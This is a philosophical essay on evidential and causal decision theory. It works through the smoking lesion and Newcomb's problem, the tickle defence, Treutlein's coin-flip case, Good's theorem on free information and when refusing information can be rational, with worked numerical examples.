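Ellery Eells started by asking how the gene causes people to smoke. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the population has the gene and that it works only by producing cravings. Nine in ten carriers crave tobacco, as do three in ten non-carriers. Smoking is worth 10 to people with the craving and slightly less than zero to everyone else, and every carrier loses 100 from the illness. People with the craving smoke and the rest don't. Three-quarters of smokers then have the gene, compared with one in eight abstainers.

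A woman with the craving who used those two figures would score smoking at 10 − 75 = −65 and abstaining at −12.5, so under EDT she would abstain. But she has noticed her craving, and among people who have it, the probability of the gene is 0.75 whether or not they smoke. She should therefore compare −65 for smoking with −75 for abstaining, and she smokes. She still doesn't know her type, since she has a one in four chance of being healthy, but she has already learned as much about it from her craving as she could have learned from smoking.

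Eells extended the argument to hidden causes that produce nothing as noticeable as a craving, as Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Eells introduced the *metatickle*, a fact about the agent's own beliefs and desires. He assumed that a hidden cause can make a rational person choose an act only by giving him beliefs and desires that make the act look best, and that the person knows this. If the person also knows what he believes and wants, his act gives him no further evidence about the cause. In Newcomb's problem, if what the predictor detected in the agent was his beliefs and desires, and the agent has examined them too, his choice is no further evidence about what is in the opaque box. Taking both boxes then has an expected payoff $1,000 higher.

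Only part of this is an assumption about introspection. Eells also had to assume that the cause affects the act in no other way, and introspection can't establish that.

Richard Jeffrey's agent needs to know less, only what he has decided by the end of deliberation. In Newcomb's problem, the ratifiability condition that Demski rediscovered rules out taking one box. Someone who has decided to take one box, and is therefore 95% confident of the million, expects 950,000 from doing so and 951,000 from switching to both at the last moment, so the decision fails the condition. Someone who has decided to take both expects 51,000 from both and 50,000 from one, so that decision passes. The test works only if there is a gap between deciding and acting and the predictor has detected the decision, so that a last-minute switch gives no further evidence about the prediction.

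This doesn't fully support the reply. Jeffrey's agent learns nothing from the act because he already learned his type from the decision, a moment before he moved his hand. To lose that knowledge, he would have to forget the decision. Eells's agent, by contrast, knew his type before he began to choose.

### Huttegger's model of deliberation

When an agent starts to deliberate, its choice looks like strong evidence about what is in the box, but by the end the choice is supposed to be no evidence. Eells's basic argument doesn't describe how this change happens. The philosopher Brian Skyrms described the process in 1982 and found that the agent could get stuck partway through.

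Let $x$ be the agent's current probability of taking both boxes, and let $g$ be how much likelier the million is given one box than given both:

$$g=P(\text{million}\mid\text{one box})-P(\text{million}\mid\text{both boxes}).$$

Under EDT, taking one box scores $1{,}000{,}000g-1{,}000$ higher than taking both, so one box leads as long as $g$ is above 0.001. In Skyrms's model, $x$ moves towards whichever choice currently scores higher. Skyrms also assumed that $g$ shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain that it will make either choice.

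The curve $g=3.2x(1-x)$ fits that description and illustrates the problem. When the agent is undecided, $g$ is 0.8, so it leans towards taking one box. As $x$ falls, so does $g$, until the two choices tie at $x\approx 0.0003$. If $x$ fell any further, taking both boxes would score higher, and $x$ would rise again. The agent therefore remains 99.97% sure of taking one box without ever becoming certain, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", as Skyrms put it. On this curve, every agent that starts less than 99.97% sure of taking both boxes ends up in this state.

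Huttegger thinks Skyrms was wrong to tie $g$ to what the agent is currently inclined to do, because an agent can be almost sure of its choice before it has finished examining itself, or still be undecided afterwards. In Huttegger's model, $g$ instead shrinks as the agent reflects, whatever its inclination, and stays at zero once it gets there. The undecided agent still leans towards one box at first. But if each round of reflection halved $g$, for example, ten rounds would bring it from 0.8 to below 0.001. From then on, taking both boxes would score higher, and the agent would end up certain of taking both. In one version of the model, it also ends up certain that the opaque box is empty.

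Why go on reflecting when the two choices tie? Huttegger's answer is that a tie is no reason to stop while the choice still carries evidence, and that the slightest further self-knowledge would break it. (Eells had a different way out, which was to give the agent a sense of urgency about reaching a decision. Huttegger objects that impatience is no part of EDT, so an impatient agent follows a new theory.)

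The model assumes that reflection drives $g$ down. According to Huttegger, an agent can expect this if it acts with *integrity*, meaning that its choice depends only on its probabilities, its utilities and a decision rule that it accepts as correct. If the agent instead believes that the predictor knows something about the agent's way of deciding that reflection would never uncover, $g$ can stay large and the agent may take one box. Huttegger describes such an agent as being of two minds, one that it can see into and one that it has to observe from outside, but doesn't call it irrational.

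David Lewis raised much the same point as an objection in 1981. He granted that a fully rational agent that knows itself never faces a Newcomb problem, but thought decision theory should also advise people who can't quite tell how strongly they want something until they act. Huttegger answers that theories should be compared in their best versions, since every theory is hard for a limited agent to apply. That seems fair when comparing EDT and CDT, but it doesn't help much with forgetting, because whether an agent has anything to forget depends on its actual limits.

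Huttegger also uses a remark by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who found it unclear how anyone could act on beliefs without at least unconscious access to them. Huttegger extends the remark to desires. Demski's robots are a counterexample to the extension, since they act on desires they can't inspect.

### Whether everyone can follow the same theory

Demski's complaint that the smoking lesion is ill-posed also supports the reply. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 agents in the first section's worked example follow EDT and know the statistics. Half of these 100 have the bad type, and smoking is worth 10 to each. They all do the same calculation, so they all make the same choice. If they all abstain, half of the abstainers among them have the bad type, and if a few smoke by accident, so do half of those. The 0.2 that made abstaining attractive was a figure for the whole population, and it doesn't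 apply to someone who knows she follows EDT. Smoking therefore scores −40 and abstaining scores −50, so they should all smoke.

One critic thought this line of argument would also imply that if everyone who ever jumped off a cliff was drunk, and so not following EDT, a sober follower of EDT would have to ignore what happened to them. She wouldn't, because a cliff kills sober jumpers in the same way as drunk ones. The smoking statistics, however, come entirely from whatever led people to smoke, so they may not be evidence about someone whose smoking has a different cause.

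A lesion that bypasses reasoning is harder to dismiss. Suppose all followers of EDT abstain, except that the lesion takes control of one carrier in a hundred and makes her smoke, and she can't tell this apart from deciding to smoke. Every smoker then has the lesion. Smoking scores −90 and abstaining about −50, so everyone the lesion doesn't control keeps abstaining, and the statistics don't change. The problem is well-posed after all, but only for agents without integrity, who treat "I smoke" as a single event in their calculation, whether they chose to smoke or the lesion made them. An agent who could tell the difference would smoke.

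The charge looks weaker when the type is the decision theory itself, as in the first section's suggestion that the bad type might consist in following CDT. But the correlation then lasts only while the agents don't know which theory they follow, as Paul Horwich thought people might not. An agent who knows she follows EDT also knows she has the good type, so she smokes. Followers of CDT smoke anyway, so apart from slips everyone smokes and the correlation is gone. Likewise, if a predictor fills the opaque box for every follower of EDT, a follower who knows her own theory knows the million is there and takes both boxes for $1,001,000. These steps follow from the set-ups and don't seem to have a published source.

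### Types that fix the decision

Caspar Oesterheld devised a case in which an agent would find it hard to notice its own type. In it, a study has found that most people who take both boxes in a problem like this one carry a certain gene, and that people who take one box don't. The predictor reads the agent's DNA and puts the million in the opaque box if the gene is missing. The case has the same structure as Yudkowsky's chewing-gum problem, with the extra $1,000 in place of the gum and the empty box in place of the abscess. Yet Oesterheld presumed that most of his readers would take one box, though many of them would chew the gum.

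Oesterheld attributed the difference to how people imagine each gene working, which neither description specifies. People imagine the gum gene as an urge that an informed person can overrule. The two-boxing gene might instead make someone comfortable with a particular decision theory, or incline her to read the study in a particular way. Eells's argument doesn't cover a gene like that, because he let the hidden cause alter the agent's beliefs and desires but assumed that she combines them by the rational rule. Huttegger's agent is better placed, provided that she also knows her rule. Oesterheld also answered the worry that the correlation would disappear once people had heard of it, by pointing out that the study's subjects could themselves have been told about an earlier study.

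A reply to Oesterheld depended on how the predictor chose the gene it reads. If it searched for a gene that correlates with taking both boxes, agents who reason alike have some influence on which gene it finds, so the predictor indirectly consults their reasoning when it reads DNA. If the gene correlates with two-boxing by coincidence, as in the gum problem, they have no such influence.

Johannes Treutlein, who had responded to Demski's robot example with a case of his own, built the *Coin Flip Creation* problem to remove this sort of doubt. A predictor tells the agent that it flipped a coin when it created her. If the coin landed heads, it put the million in the box and made her an agent who would take one box in this very problem. If it landed tails, the predictor left the box empty and made her an agent who would take both. She doesn't know how it did this. It may have installed a whole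 decision theory or added a single fixed rule to an ordinary messy brain.

Treutlein accepted the tickle defence for the smoking lesion, at least where the lesion works through the utility function and the agent can observe it. In his own problem, almost nothing the agent could notice about herself would support the same defence. The predictor fixed the act itself, so the act remains as informative as before even if she notices a leaning or a conviction, unless it tells her for certain what she will do. Treutlein did not think that reading her own source code would settle the matter either, because she would still have to treat her decision as open in order to make one. So $g$ stays at 1, and a follower of EDT takes one box. Treutlein held that CDT and functional decision theory both recommend taking two, because the coin landed before the agent existed and was not itself a decision procedure.

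Suppose an agent created on heads knew her type. She would know that the box was full, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes, but by stipulation she would take only one. So either she doesn't know her type or she doesn't do what EDT recommends.

In Treutlein's second version, the predictor flips the coin and creates the agent as before, but then simulates her decision and fills the box according to the simulation. Every agent ends up with the same money as in the first version. He expected followers of updateless theories to switch to taking only one box, since the contents now depend on what their decision procedure does. He found it odd that the best choice would change when the payoffs and the correlation stayed the same. The two versions are equivalent for an agent wondering about her type, because her choice is equally good evidence of how the coin landed in both.

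One objector imagined three teachers who bring up orphans to follow EDT, CDT and a logical decision theory (the family that includes functional decision theory). The predictor makes six children, three on heads and three on tails, and gives each teacher one of each. When the children face the choice, both of the EDT teacher's pupils try to take one box. The heads child gets the million, but the tails child is surprised to find that he has taken both boxes and has $1,000. Both of the CDT teacher's pupils try to take two boxes, but the heads child is surprised to have taken only one and gets the million. The coin determines what the children do, whatever they intend, so every pair ends up with $1,001,000 between them and the children's success isn't due to EDT.

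Treutlein answered that if the lessons really changed how the children decide, the correlation with the coin would vanish, which the problem rules out. If it survives the lessons, the predictor must have allowed for them, most simply by making tails children who never find EDT convincing. Those children take both boxes quite willingly. (He suggested that his opponent's failure to be convinced might be a sign of how his own coin had landed.)

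This removes the surprise, but it makes being convinced by an argument a symptom. A child like that would see herself as acting with integrity, since she acts on her own beliefs and desires and on a rule she accepts. She can't know which rule she will accept until she has thought it through. Once she has made up her mind for good, and knows it, she learns nothing more from acting, so she gets the news when she decides, as Jeffrey's agent did.

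Other critics deny that this is a decision problem, because no advice could change what the agent does. Treutlein pointed out that physics determines everyone's choices. The critics can reply that a good argument may still change what an ordinary deterministic agent chooses, but it can't change what an agent created on tails chooses on this one question. That seems right, and it makes the case a poor test of which theory to recommend. But the agent still learns how the coin landed when she finds herself holding one box.

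Anthony DiGiovanni's essay *How to not do decision theory backwards* also counts Treutlein's description of the problem among its examples of arguing from a verdict. It cites an argument by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn that depends on whether agents know their type, though it doesn't discuss that question itself. Spohn suggested that someone deliberating in front of the boxes is discovering what she was committed to all along, rather than deciding at that moment. On his account, her commitment came before the prediction and influenced it, so even CDT recommends taking one box. Eells also relied on self-knowledge but concluded that the agent should take two boxes, because he treated what the predictor detected as a given fact about her, whereas Spohn treats it as her own decision. Spohn admitted that it sounds strange to have decided without ever having reflected. If he is right, though,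 a person finds out her type by deliberating, and she could well be surprised.

### A case with nothing hidden

Self-knowledge may also fail to make EDT and CDT agree for a reason unrelated to types. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, reads Eells and Jeffrey as both conditioning on *confounders*, the factors responsible for a misleading correlation between act and outcome. Vassend's counterexample has no confounders to condition on. Someone who knows nothing about computers owns one that works well but sometimes freezes, and there is no repair shop nearby. She should leave it alone, because that won't change how it runs and tinkering would probably make it worse.

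EDT has trouble with that piece of reasoning, though not with its conclusion. Say the computer gets through the week with probability 0.9 if she leaves it alone and 0.5 if she tinkers, and there is a 10% chance that she will tinker. Her overall probability that it gets through is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. Learning that she will leave it alone raises this to 0.9, so doing nothing counts as good news about the machine. An overall probability is an average of the conditional ones, and it can't equal the highest of them while the others pull it down. Under CDT, she can keep one set of probabilities for the undisturbed computer and another for what happens if she interferes. (The clash disappears if she is already certain that she won't tinker, because the average then has only one term.)

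An evidentialist can accept that doing nothing is good news and still choose correctly. Vassend thinks a theory should also give the right reasons, which is fair, but the case involves no fact about the chooser that she could discover or forget. Vassend's warning about the smoking problem is more relevant here. Evidentialists could get CDT's verdict by simply declaring that, for them, the probability of cancer given smoking equals its probability if someone *made* them smoke. If that were allowed, the two theories would differ only in name. So an agent who claims that she learns nothing from her choice has to say what she already knows that makes this true.

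### How much self-knowledge is enough

A reflective agent can say she already knows her type only if her type influences her choice entirely through things she can inspect, such as a craving, a belief or her decision rule. The smoker whom the lesion takes over doesn't meet this condition, and an agent created by coin flip doesn't meet it until she has decided.

She must also do this inspection before she chooses, though it need not be perfect. The gap between the two probabilities must be below 0.1 in the first section's worked example and below 0.001 in Newcomb's problem. A person might know herself well enough to choose smoking and still be a hundred times too uncertain to take both boxes. A difference too small to affect one choice can also add up over many, as it would for robots that remembered thousands of decisions.

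Finally, she has to remember what she knew. The philosopher Frank Ramsey held that a person's present choice can't be a sign of the past for her as she makes it, but he allowed that it can be one for other people, and for her later on. The woman with the craving learned nothing about her genes from smoking the cigarette. But if a year later she remembers the cigarette and has forgotten the craving, the cigarette is evidence that she has the gene, with probability 0.75. The probability is also 0.75 if she remembers only the craving, so she would have to forget both to get back to even odds.

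## Whether it is rational to refuse free information

Newcomb's problem is one of the exceptions to a theorem about free information that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. According to the theorem, an agent who maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by learning something free before she chooses, since she can always ignore a fact that doesn't help her. (Frank Ramsey had sketched the result on two manuscript pages in the 1920s, as Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge*.) If the theorem had no exceptions, no agent would have a practical reason to avoid evidence about her type, and it would be hard to see why a woman should want to forget such evidence to get back to even odds about her genes.

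### Good's theorem

Sven Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses. Each is equally likely to win, and a bet on either wins $1 or loses $2, so a bettor does best not to bet. Suppose she can first hear an accurate weather forecast for free. Rain and sun are equally likely, and one horse wins three times in four in the rain, the other three times in four in the sun. Once she knows the weather, a bet on the horse it favors is worth 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $2 = $0.25. The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it chooses, which here is 25 cents.

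For the general proof, let $P(s)$ be the agent's probability for state $s$, and $u(a,s)$ the utility of act $a$ in that state. She can choose an act now, or first learn which of several findings $e$ is true.

$$\text{Choose now:}\quad \max_a\sum_e P(e)\sum_s P(s\mid e)\,u(a,s)$$

$$\text{Learn first:}\quad \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a\sum_s P(s\mid e)\,u(a,s)$$

An agent who chooses now has to use the same act whatever the finding would have been. If she learns first, she can pick the best act for each finding, which is at least as good under that finding as any act she could have chosen in advance. This remains true when we average over the findings, so learning first is never worth less than choosing now, and it is worth more unless a single act would be best whatever she found.

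Skyrms sets out several assumptions behind the proof. The states must not depend on which act she chooses or on whether she looks. Costello violates this in an Abbott and Costello film that Skyrms mentions, when he lights a match to make sure that it is dry. Each act must be worth as much in a given state after she has looked as before. She must also be certain that she will *conditionalize*, so that her new probability for each state is her old probability for it given the finding, and that she will then choose the best act by those probabilities. Someone who updates perfectly but then compulsively picks the worst bet has good reason to stay ignorant.

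### Paying to keep the box closed

Suppose a Newcomb player may look into the opaque box before she chooses. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and does just as well with people who receive this offer. If the player follows EDT and looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this. Before she decides whether to look, she therefore gets these scores:

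- Stay ignorant and take one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = **$990,000**
- Look and take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = **$11,000**

She should pay up to $979,000 not to look.

Both lines of Good's proof use the same probability for each finding. The player can't do that under EDT, because the probability that the box is full is 0.99 given that she takes one box without looking, and 0.01 given that she looks. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Wolfgang Schwarz identifies the condition an evidentialist needs for the proof to work and finds that this case violates it.

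Schwarz shows that describing the states differently does not save Good's theorem. Suppose the states are whether the prediction is *right* or wrong, which doesn't depend on what the player does. Good's assumptions then seem to hold, but his formula can greatly overvalue looking. If a player is convinced that she will refuse to look and take one box, she is nearly certain that the box is full. Good's formula therefore values looking at nearly $1,001,000, as if she could look, find the million and take everything. Under EDT, she should expect to find the box empty if she looks. Schwarz concludes that Good's expression for the value of learning is a shortcut that works in ordinary cases, not a proper application of the theory.

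So the theorem is at fault, in the sense that it guarantees too much. Lewis faults EDT as well, complaining that it commends the ostrich. His complaint seems to fit someone who would give up $979,000 to keep a box closed, but Isaacs and Levinstein don't think it describes her fairly. In their version, the experimenters will reveal the contents unless she pays $1. She pays because she foresees a later choice that she already considers a bad one. Paying is a poor substitute for committing herself to taking one box. If she could do that, she would, and she could then look for free.

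A follower of CDT wouldn't pay a cent to avoid looking, since she takes both boxes either way. Whether a follower of EDT is wrong to pay depends on the original dispute about Newcomb's problem, because the predictor's record is a reason not to look if and only if it is a reason to take one box. The refusal therefore adds little to the case against EDT, except to show how much a follower may have to pay because her judgments before and after looking differ.

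Skyrms drew a consequence for the reply that a reflective agent already knows her type. Self-knowledge is information too. If an evidentialist expects further reflection to lead her to take both boxes, and the predictor is as accurate about people who reflect as about people who don't, she has the same reason to stop reflecting as she had not to look. Skyrms therefore argued that an evidentialist can't simply add a requirement like ratifiability to her theory, because by her own reckoning it might be better not to meet it. Under CDT the requirement comes almost for free, since an agent who takes in what she learns while deliberating won't settle on an act that looks worse once she is about to do it. (The argument has no force against an agent who knew herself thoroughly before she began, since she has nothing left to refuse.)

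### Causalists who would rather not know

According to Skyrms, Good's theorem holds under CDT if two conditions are met. First, learning something must not change how much the agent values any outcome. Second, it may change her beliefs about which state she is in, but not about what an act would lead to in a given state. The second condition is met automatically if the states are detailed enough to include every relevant causal fact.

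Schwarz finds this repair unconvincing and gives two cases in which a follower of CDT would refuse free information. In one, a player chooses between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has filled the boxes according to whether she expected the player to look.

| | Forecast: she looks | Forecast: she doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
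| Take the black box | $1 | $0 |
| Take the white box | $0 | $2 |

The player thinks the predictor is equally likely to have made each forecast. If she doesn't look, she takes the white box because she values it at $1 and the black box at 50 cents. If she looks, she will become confident that the predictor expected her to look, and will take the black box, which she now values at only 50 cents. So under CDT, she should pay up to 50 cents to avoid learning about the weather.

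The weather is irrelevant. Looking harms her because she also learns that she is someone who looks. Schwarz's general condition for a causalist is that the probability of each finding must not depend causally on whether she looks, and the probability of finding "I looked" does. A test that reveals one's type raises the same difficulty if agents of different types are not equally likely to take it. Under EDT she should also refuse, because if the predictor is almost never wrong, looking leads to about $1 and not looking to about $2.

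This reverses the Newcomb player's problem. She counts her choice as evidence about the box until she looks, and then it is no longer evidence. The causalist at the window doesn't count looking as evidence about the forecast while she is deciding whether to look, but she does once she has looked. Each pays to stop herself from later acting on probabilities that she isn't using now.

In the other case, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the player would take if she had no reason to prefer either, and has put $1 in that one. The psychologist didn't expect anyone else to see where the dollar went, but someone did, and offers the player a note that is 90% likely to name the right box. Without the note, the player can count on getting the dollar. If she reads it, she will follow it and can expect only 90 cents, so under CDT she would prefer not to read it. But if she has no idea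 which box she is about to take, she assigns each an expected value of 50 cents. Good's proof takes the value of choosing now to be that of the best available act, which is 50 cents here, although choosing now is worth $1.

These cases show that followers of CDT can also refuse free information, though the sums are small and both cases depend on someone who has predicted the player. One could defend Skyrms by saying that looking out of the window reveals something about a forecast as well as the weather, so it isn't a pure observation of the weather. That seems right, but it narrows the theorem considerably. An agent could rely on the theorem only if she already knew what the act of finding out would teach her about herself.

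Skyrms described a case in which causal decision theorists do better not to deliberate. A demon who is good at predicting which of two boxes a player will choose puts money in the other one, $1,000 if it is box A and $1,100 if it is box B. As in Demski's coin game, leaning towards either option makes the other look better, so she could deliberate forever. Randomizing would settle the matter, but the demon will boil her in oil if she tries. Under CDT, she may do best to pick a box at once. This isn't a counterexample to Good's theorem, because deliberation that might never end isn't free.

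### Letting the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't look now*, think that the usual advice to look before you leap conflates learning the answer to a question with making one's act depend on it. They argue that an agent should make her act depend on the answer whenever she can do so for free. Looking is often a way to do that, but not always.

One of their examples is a clock with a single hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. Someone who glances at it can tell the position only to within one step, so if the hand is at 52, she learns only that it is at 51, 52 or 53. Two of those numbers are odd, so her probability that the hand is at an odd number rises from one-half to two-thirds, and she will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is. She loses the bet because 52 is even. Wherever the hand is, looking leads her to make a losing bet on odd or even, because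 two of the three positions she considers possible are neighbours of the true one, and neighbouring numbers are never both odd or both even. Anyone who works this out beforehand will see that looking is certain to lose her 60 cents, while she would lose nothing by not betting.

After the glance, she can't reason that seeing "51, 52 or 53" means the hand must be at 52, because she doesn't know exactly what her evidence is. For all she can tell, the hand is at 53 and her evidence is "52, 53 or 54". Ahmed and Salow expect the objection that nobody can act on evidence she can't identify, and reply with an example from the ancient philosopher Chrysippus. A dog reaches a place where three paths meet, smells no quarry on two of them, and sets off down the third. It acts sensibly on a belief that it doesn't know it has. Like Demski's robots, the dog is meant to show that an agent can act on a belief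 without any access to it, which Stalnaker doubts.

The other example involves preferences that neither EDT nor CDT permits. A lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. Most people would rather win $5 million on the numbers 2 to 11 than $1 million on the numbers 1 to 11. But most would also take a certain $1 million over a gamble that pays $5 million on 2 to 11, $1 million on 12 to 100 and nothing on 1. If they learned before choosing that the number was 11 or lower, the two choices would become identical, and they would have to go against one of these preferences. So in at least one of the two situations, they would rather not be told whether the number is above 11.

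Ahmed and Salow accept Good's reasoning but reject his premises in both examples. Their replacement principle concerns the options available to the agent. Suppose she has to bet on heads or tails and can give instructions to a computer that will know whether it is raining, which she doesn't need to learn herself. She can tell it to bet on heads if it is raining and tails otherwise, to do the reverse, to bet on heads whatever the weather, or to bet on tails whatever the weather. These options include everything she could have done without the computer, so having it can't leave her worse off.

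Ahmed and Salow don't apply the principle to Newcomb's problem, but it is useful there. Suppose a machine can see into the opaque box and will follow the player's instructions, such as "take only the opaque box, whatever is in it". If the predictor foresees instructions as well as it foresees choices, that instruction is worth $990,000 to a follower of EDT, and she has no reason to refuse the machine. If she looks into the box herself, she loses this option, because she knows that she won't carry out the plan. So the information harms her only when she is free to act on it, and a blindfold is worth only as much to her as the plan it lets her carry out.

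### Ignorance for its own sake

People also avoid information because they don't want to feel bad. In 2008 Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld asked whether a theory of rational choice should ever allow an agent to pay not to see *cost-free* data. In a passage that Neth quotes, they say that the only theory they knew of that never allows this is the Bayesian one with a single, suitably well-behaved set of prior probabilities. News that makes someone miserable isn't cost-free, even when nobody charges for it. A patient who pays to avoid hearing a diagnosis may do so to have a few pleasant weeks, and Good's theorem doesn't show that this is irrational.

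The Newcomb player cares only about money and pays to keep the information from changing her decision, whereas the patient wants peace of mind. We can tell these motives apart by asking whether the person would still pay if she had no decision left to make. Once the player has taken one box and can no longer change her choice, she will be glad to look inside, but the patient will still want not to know.

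(A reader who avoids finding out who the villain is in a crime novel falls somewhere between them, since knowing spoils the book she is about to choose. Schwarz uses this case, which he adapts from Bradley and Steele, to bring out a subtle gap in Good's proof. Someone who reads the plot summary learns who the villain is and also that she now knows it. It is the second fact that ruins the suspense, and she would learn it whatever the summary revealed. The things she might learn therefore don't divide up all the possibilities, as the proof needs them to.)

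Isaacs and Levinstein wanted a case in which an agent pays for ignorance that is neither pleasant nor useful, as Lewis's charge requires. In their case, John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds with a coloured light. In each round the light is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads, and otherwise it is green. When John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. His captors erase his memory after each round. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

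John now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is. If he is someone who doesn't pay, the probability of torture is 0.9. If he is someone who pays, the light might be red only because this is the second round and he rigged it in the first, so it is weaker evidence of tails. In a version where one round has a bright light and the other a dim one, and a second coin decides which comes first, the probability of torture is about 0.867 if he pays. Under EDT, he should pay. If avoiding torture is worth $1,000,000 to him, the difference is worth about $33,000.

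He gets nothing for his dollar, since the captors torture people who pay just as often as people who don't. No later choice depends on what he believes, so he isn't protecting a plan as the Newcomb player was. CDT and functional decision theory both recommend keeping the money. Isaacs and Levinstein also note that the tickle defence is no help, because John's belief depends on what he actually chooses and not on any craving that he could notice first. (They added the bright and dim lights because, on one disputed view of how to reason when you don't know what time it is, paying makes no difference to the probability in the original version. They also grant that a ratifiability requirement would probably change EDT's verdict, but they distrust such requirements because these sometimes forbid every option.)

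This seems to be a real fault in EDT, and a more serious one than the Newcomb player's blindfold, but its scope is narrow. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has suggested calling a theory ostrich-like only if it recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes one think everything is fantastic. Isaacs and Levinstein prefer not to argue about the word but agree with him that EDT doesn't recommend the pill. Taking it is no evidence that everything is fantastic. John's payment is different because it is evidence that he paid before, which changes what the red light means.

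A smoker who erases her memory of a cigarette is in the same position as someone who takes the pill. As long as the decision to erase the memory isn't itself a sign of the gene, erasing it doesn't improve her prospects of health, and EDT gives her no reason to do it. The ostrich charge therefore doesn't imply that evidentialists should want to forget their choices.

### Doubting one's own future reasoning

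Good's proof also requires the agent to be *certain* that she will conditionalize. Neth argues that hardly anyone should be certain of this, because it is an empirical question how a person's beliefs will change when she learns something, and a stroke or an ordinary fallacy could make them change badly. Even an agent who always reasons perfectly can be right to allow for the chance that she won't.

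Any such doubt can make free information worth refusing, under both EDT and CDT. Neth's example is Ann, who knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 or losing $2, or she can decline. The bet has an expected value of −50 cents, so she declines if she decides now. She could see the first toss before deciding, but she thinks there is a small probability ε that she would then commit the gambler's fallacy, become 90% confident that the second toss would come out the other way, and take the bet. Seeing the first toss is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her, which is negative however small ε is.

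Ann could learn nothing useful from the first toss in the earlier case, so Neth adds one in which she can. The coin may be biased, and after one head, the proper probability of another is two-thirds. Ann can then make a moderate bet on another head, which wins or loses $1, or a reckless one, which wins $2 or loses $10. If she updates correctly, she makes the moderate bet, which is worth one-third of a dollar. If she overreacts and becomes 90% confident, she makes the reckless bet, which she now values at −$2. If ε is the probability she gives to overreacting, seeing the first toss is worth ⅓(1 − ε) − 2ε dollars, so she should refuse to see it if ε is more than one-seventh.

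Neth proves two results for agents whose mistakes in updating aren't correlated with the truth. (This excludes a clairvoyant who ignores her evidence and is always right.) If such an agent has any doubt about whether she will conditionalize, there is some set of bets for which free information would leave her worse off in expectation. Doubt of this kind also never makes information more valuable than it would be to someone certain of conditionalizing. Neth thinks this explains some ordinary caution better than fear of bad news does. A teacher who marks essays without seeing the names may worry about giving too much weight to a student's earlier grades, and an investor may avoid checking prices every day because she would read too much into small movements.

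This matters for an agent that expects to forget. Neth doesn't discuss forgetting, but an agent that forgets something old as it learns something new ends up with different probabilities from the ones conditionalizing would give it. Take the agent from the first section, which has smoked for three days and gives odds of 64 to 1 that it is the bad type. It can win $10 by correctly naming its type, and loses $10 if it is wrong. Based on its record, it answers "bad", which is worth about $9.69 in expectation. A friend who is right 80% of the time then offers a free guess. If the agent remembers its record, the guess can't change its answer, since even a guess of "good" would leave the odds at 16 to 1 in favor of "bad". But if hearing the guess made it forget the record, it would return to even odds, repeat whatever the friend said, and expect only $6. If that happens with probability ε, listening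 costs it about $3.69ε in expectation.

If the agent were going to lose the record before answering anyway, it should listen, because the guess would be worth $6 and without it the agent could at best break even. Expecting to forget is a reason to refuse information when the information itself makes the agent forget, or when refusing lets the agent act before it forgets.

Skyrms gives a condition for when an agent should regard a coming change in its beliefs as learning. On the supposition that the agent will end up with probability $x$ for a claim, its present probability for that claim must also be $x$. Ulysses fails this condition before he meets the sirens, because he thinks the rocks are dangerous even on the supposition that the song will persuade him they are safe. So he has himself tied to the mast. An agent also fails the condition if it has just smoked for the first time, gives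 a probability of 0.8 to being the bad type, and is about to forget the cigarette. It knows that it will end up at 0.5, but on that supposition its probability for being the bad type is still 0.8. Before it chose, its probability was 0.5, and a plan to forget whatever it did would have met the condition, because it would have expected to stay at 0.5.

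## What paying to learn one's type reveals

Good's theorem doesn't cover a test of the agent's own type if some types are keener than others to take it. An agent then learns something about itself by buying the test, before it sees the result.

In the smoking example from the first section, half of all agents have the bad type, the illness lowers an agent's payoff by 100, a cigarette raises it by 10, and untested agents' choices match their type 80% of the time. Suppose a clinic now sells a perfectly accurate test at a price of $c$, in the same units. Nobody appears to have published calculations for this case, so the ones below are worked out from these figures.

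### What the test changes

As before, an agent that knows its type smokes under both EDT and CDT. If $x$ is the probability of the bad type given that the agent buys, buying is worth $10-100x-c$. An agent that follows EDT and doesn't buy will abstain, which scores −20. So the advantage of buying is

$$10-100(x-0.2)-c.$$

The 10 is the value of the cigarette that the agent would otherwise have gone without. The middle term reflects what buying the test indicates about the agent's type, since the probability of the bad type is 0.2 for an agent that abstains untested and $x$ for one that buys. The test result will be either terrible or excellent news, but it adds no further term because the probability of the bad type averages to $x$ over the two results and the agent smokes after either.

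If both types are equally likely to buy, $x$ is 0.5 and even a free test scores −40. The agent refuses it because it would gain a cigarette worth 10 but lose good news worth 30. If the clinic were going to tell the agent the result anyway, the agent would pay up to 20 not to hear it, provided that paying for silence isn't a sign of type either.

| Probability of bad type given buying | Score of a free test | Most an EDT agent would pay |
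|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 for the test |
| 0.2 | −10 | 10 for the test |
| 0.3 | −20 | nothing either way |
| 0.5 | −40 | 20 to avoid it |
| 0.7 | −60 | 40 to avoid it |

In general, the agent buys only if $x$ is below $0.3-c/100$. The bottom row might describe a clinic whose customers mostly come because they already suspect a bad result.

A follower of CDT smokes whether or not it takes the test, so it scores $-40$ without the test and $-40-c$ if it pays $c$ for it. It therefore won't pay for the test, but it is indifferent to a free one.

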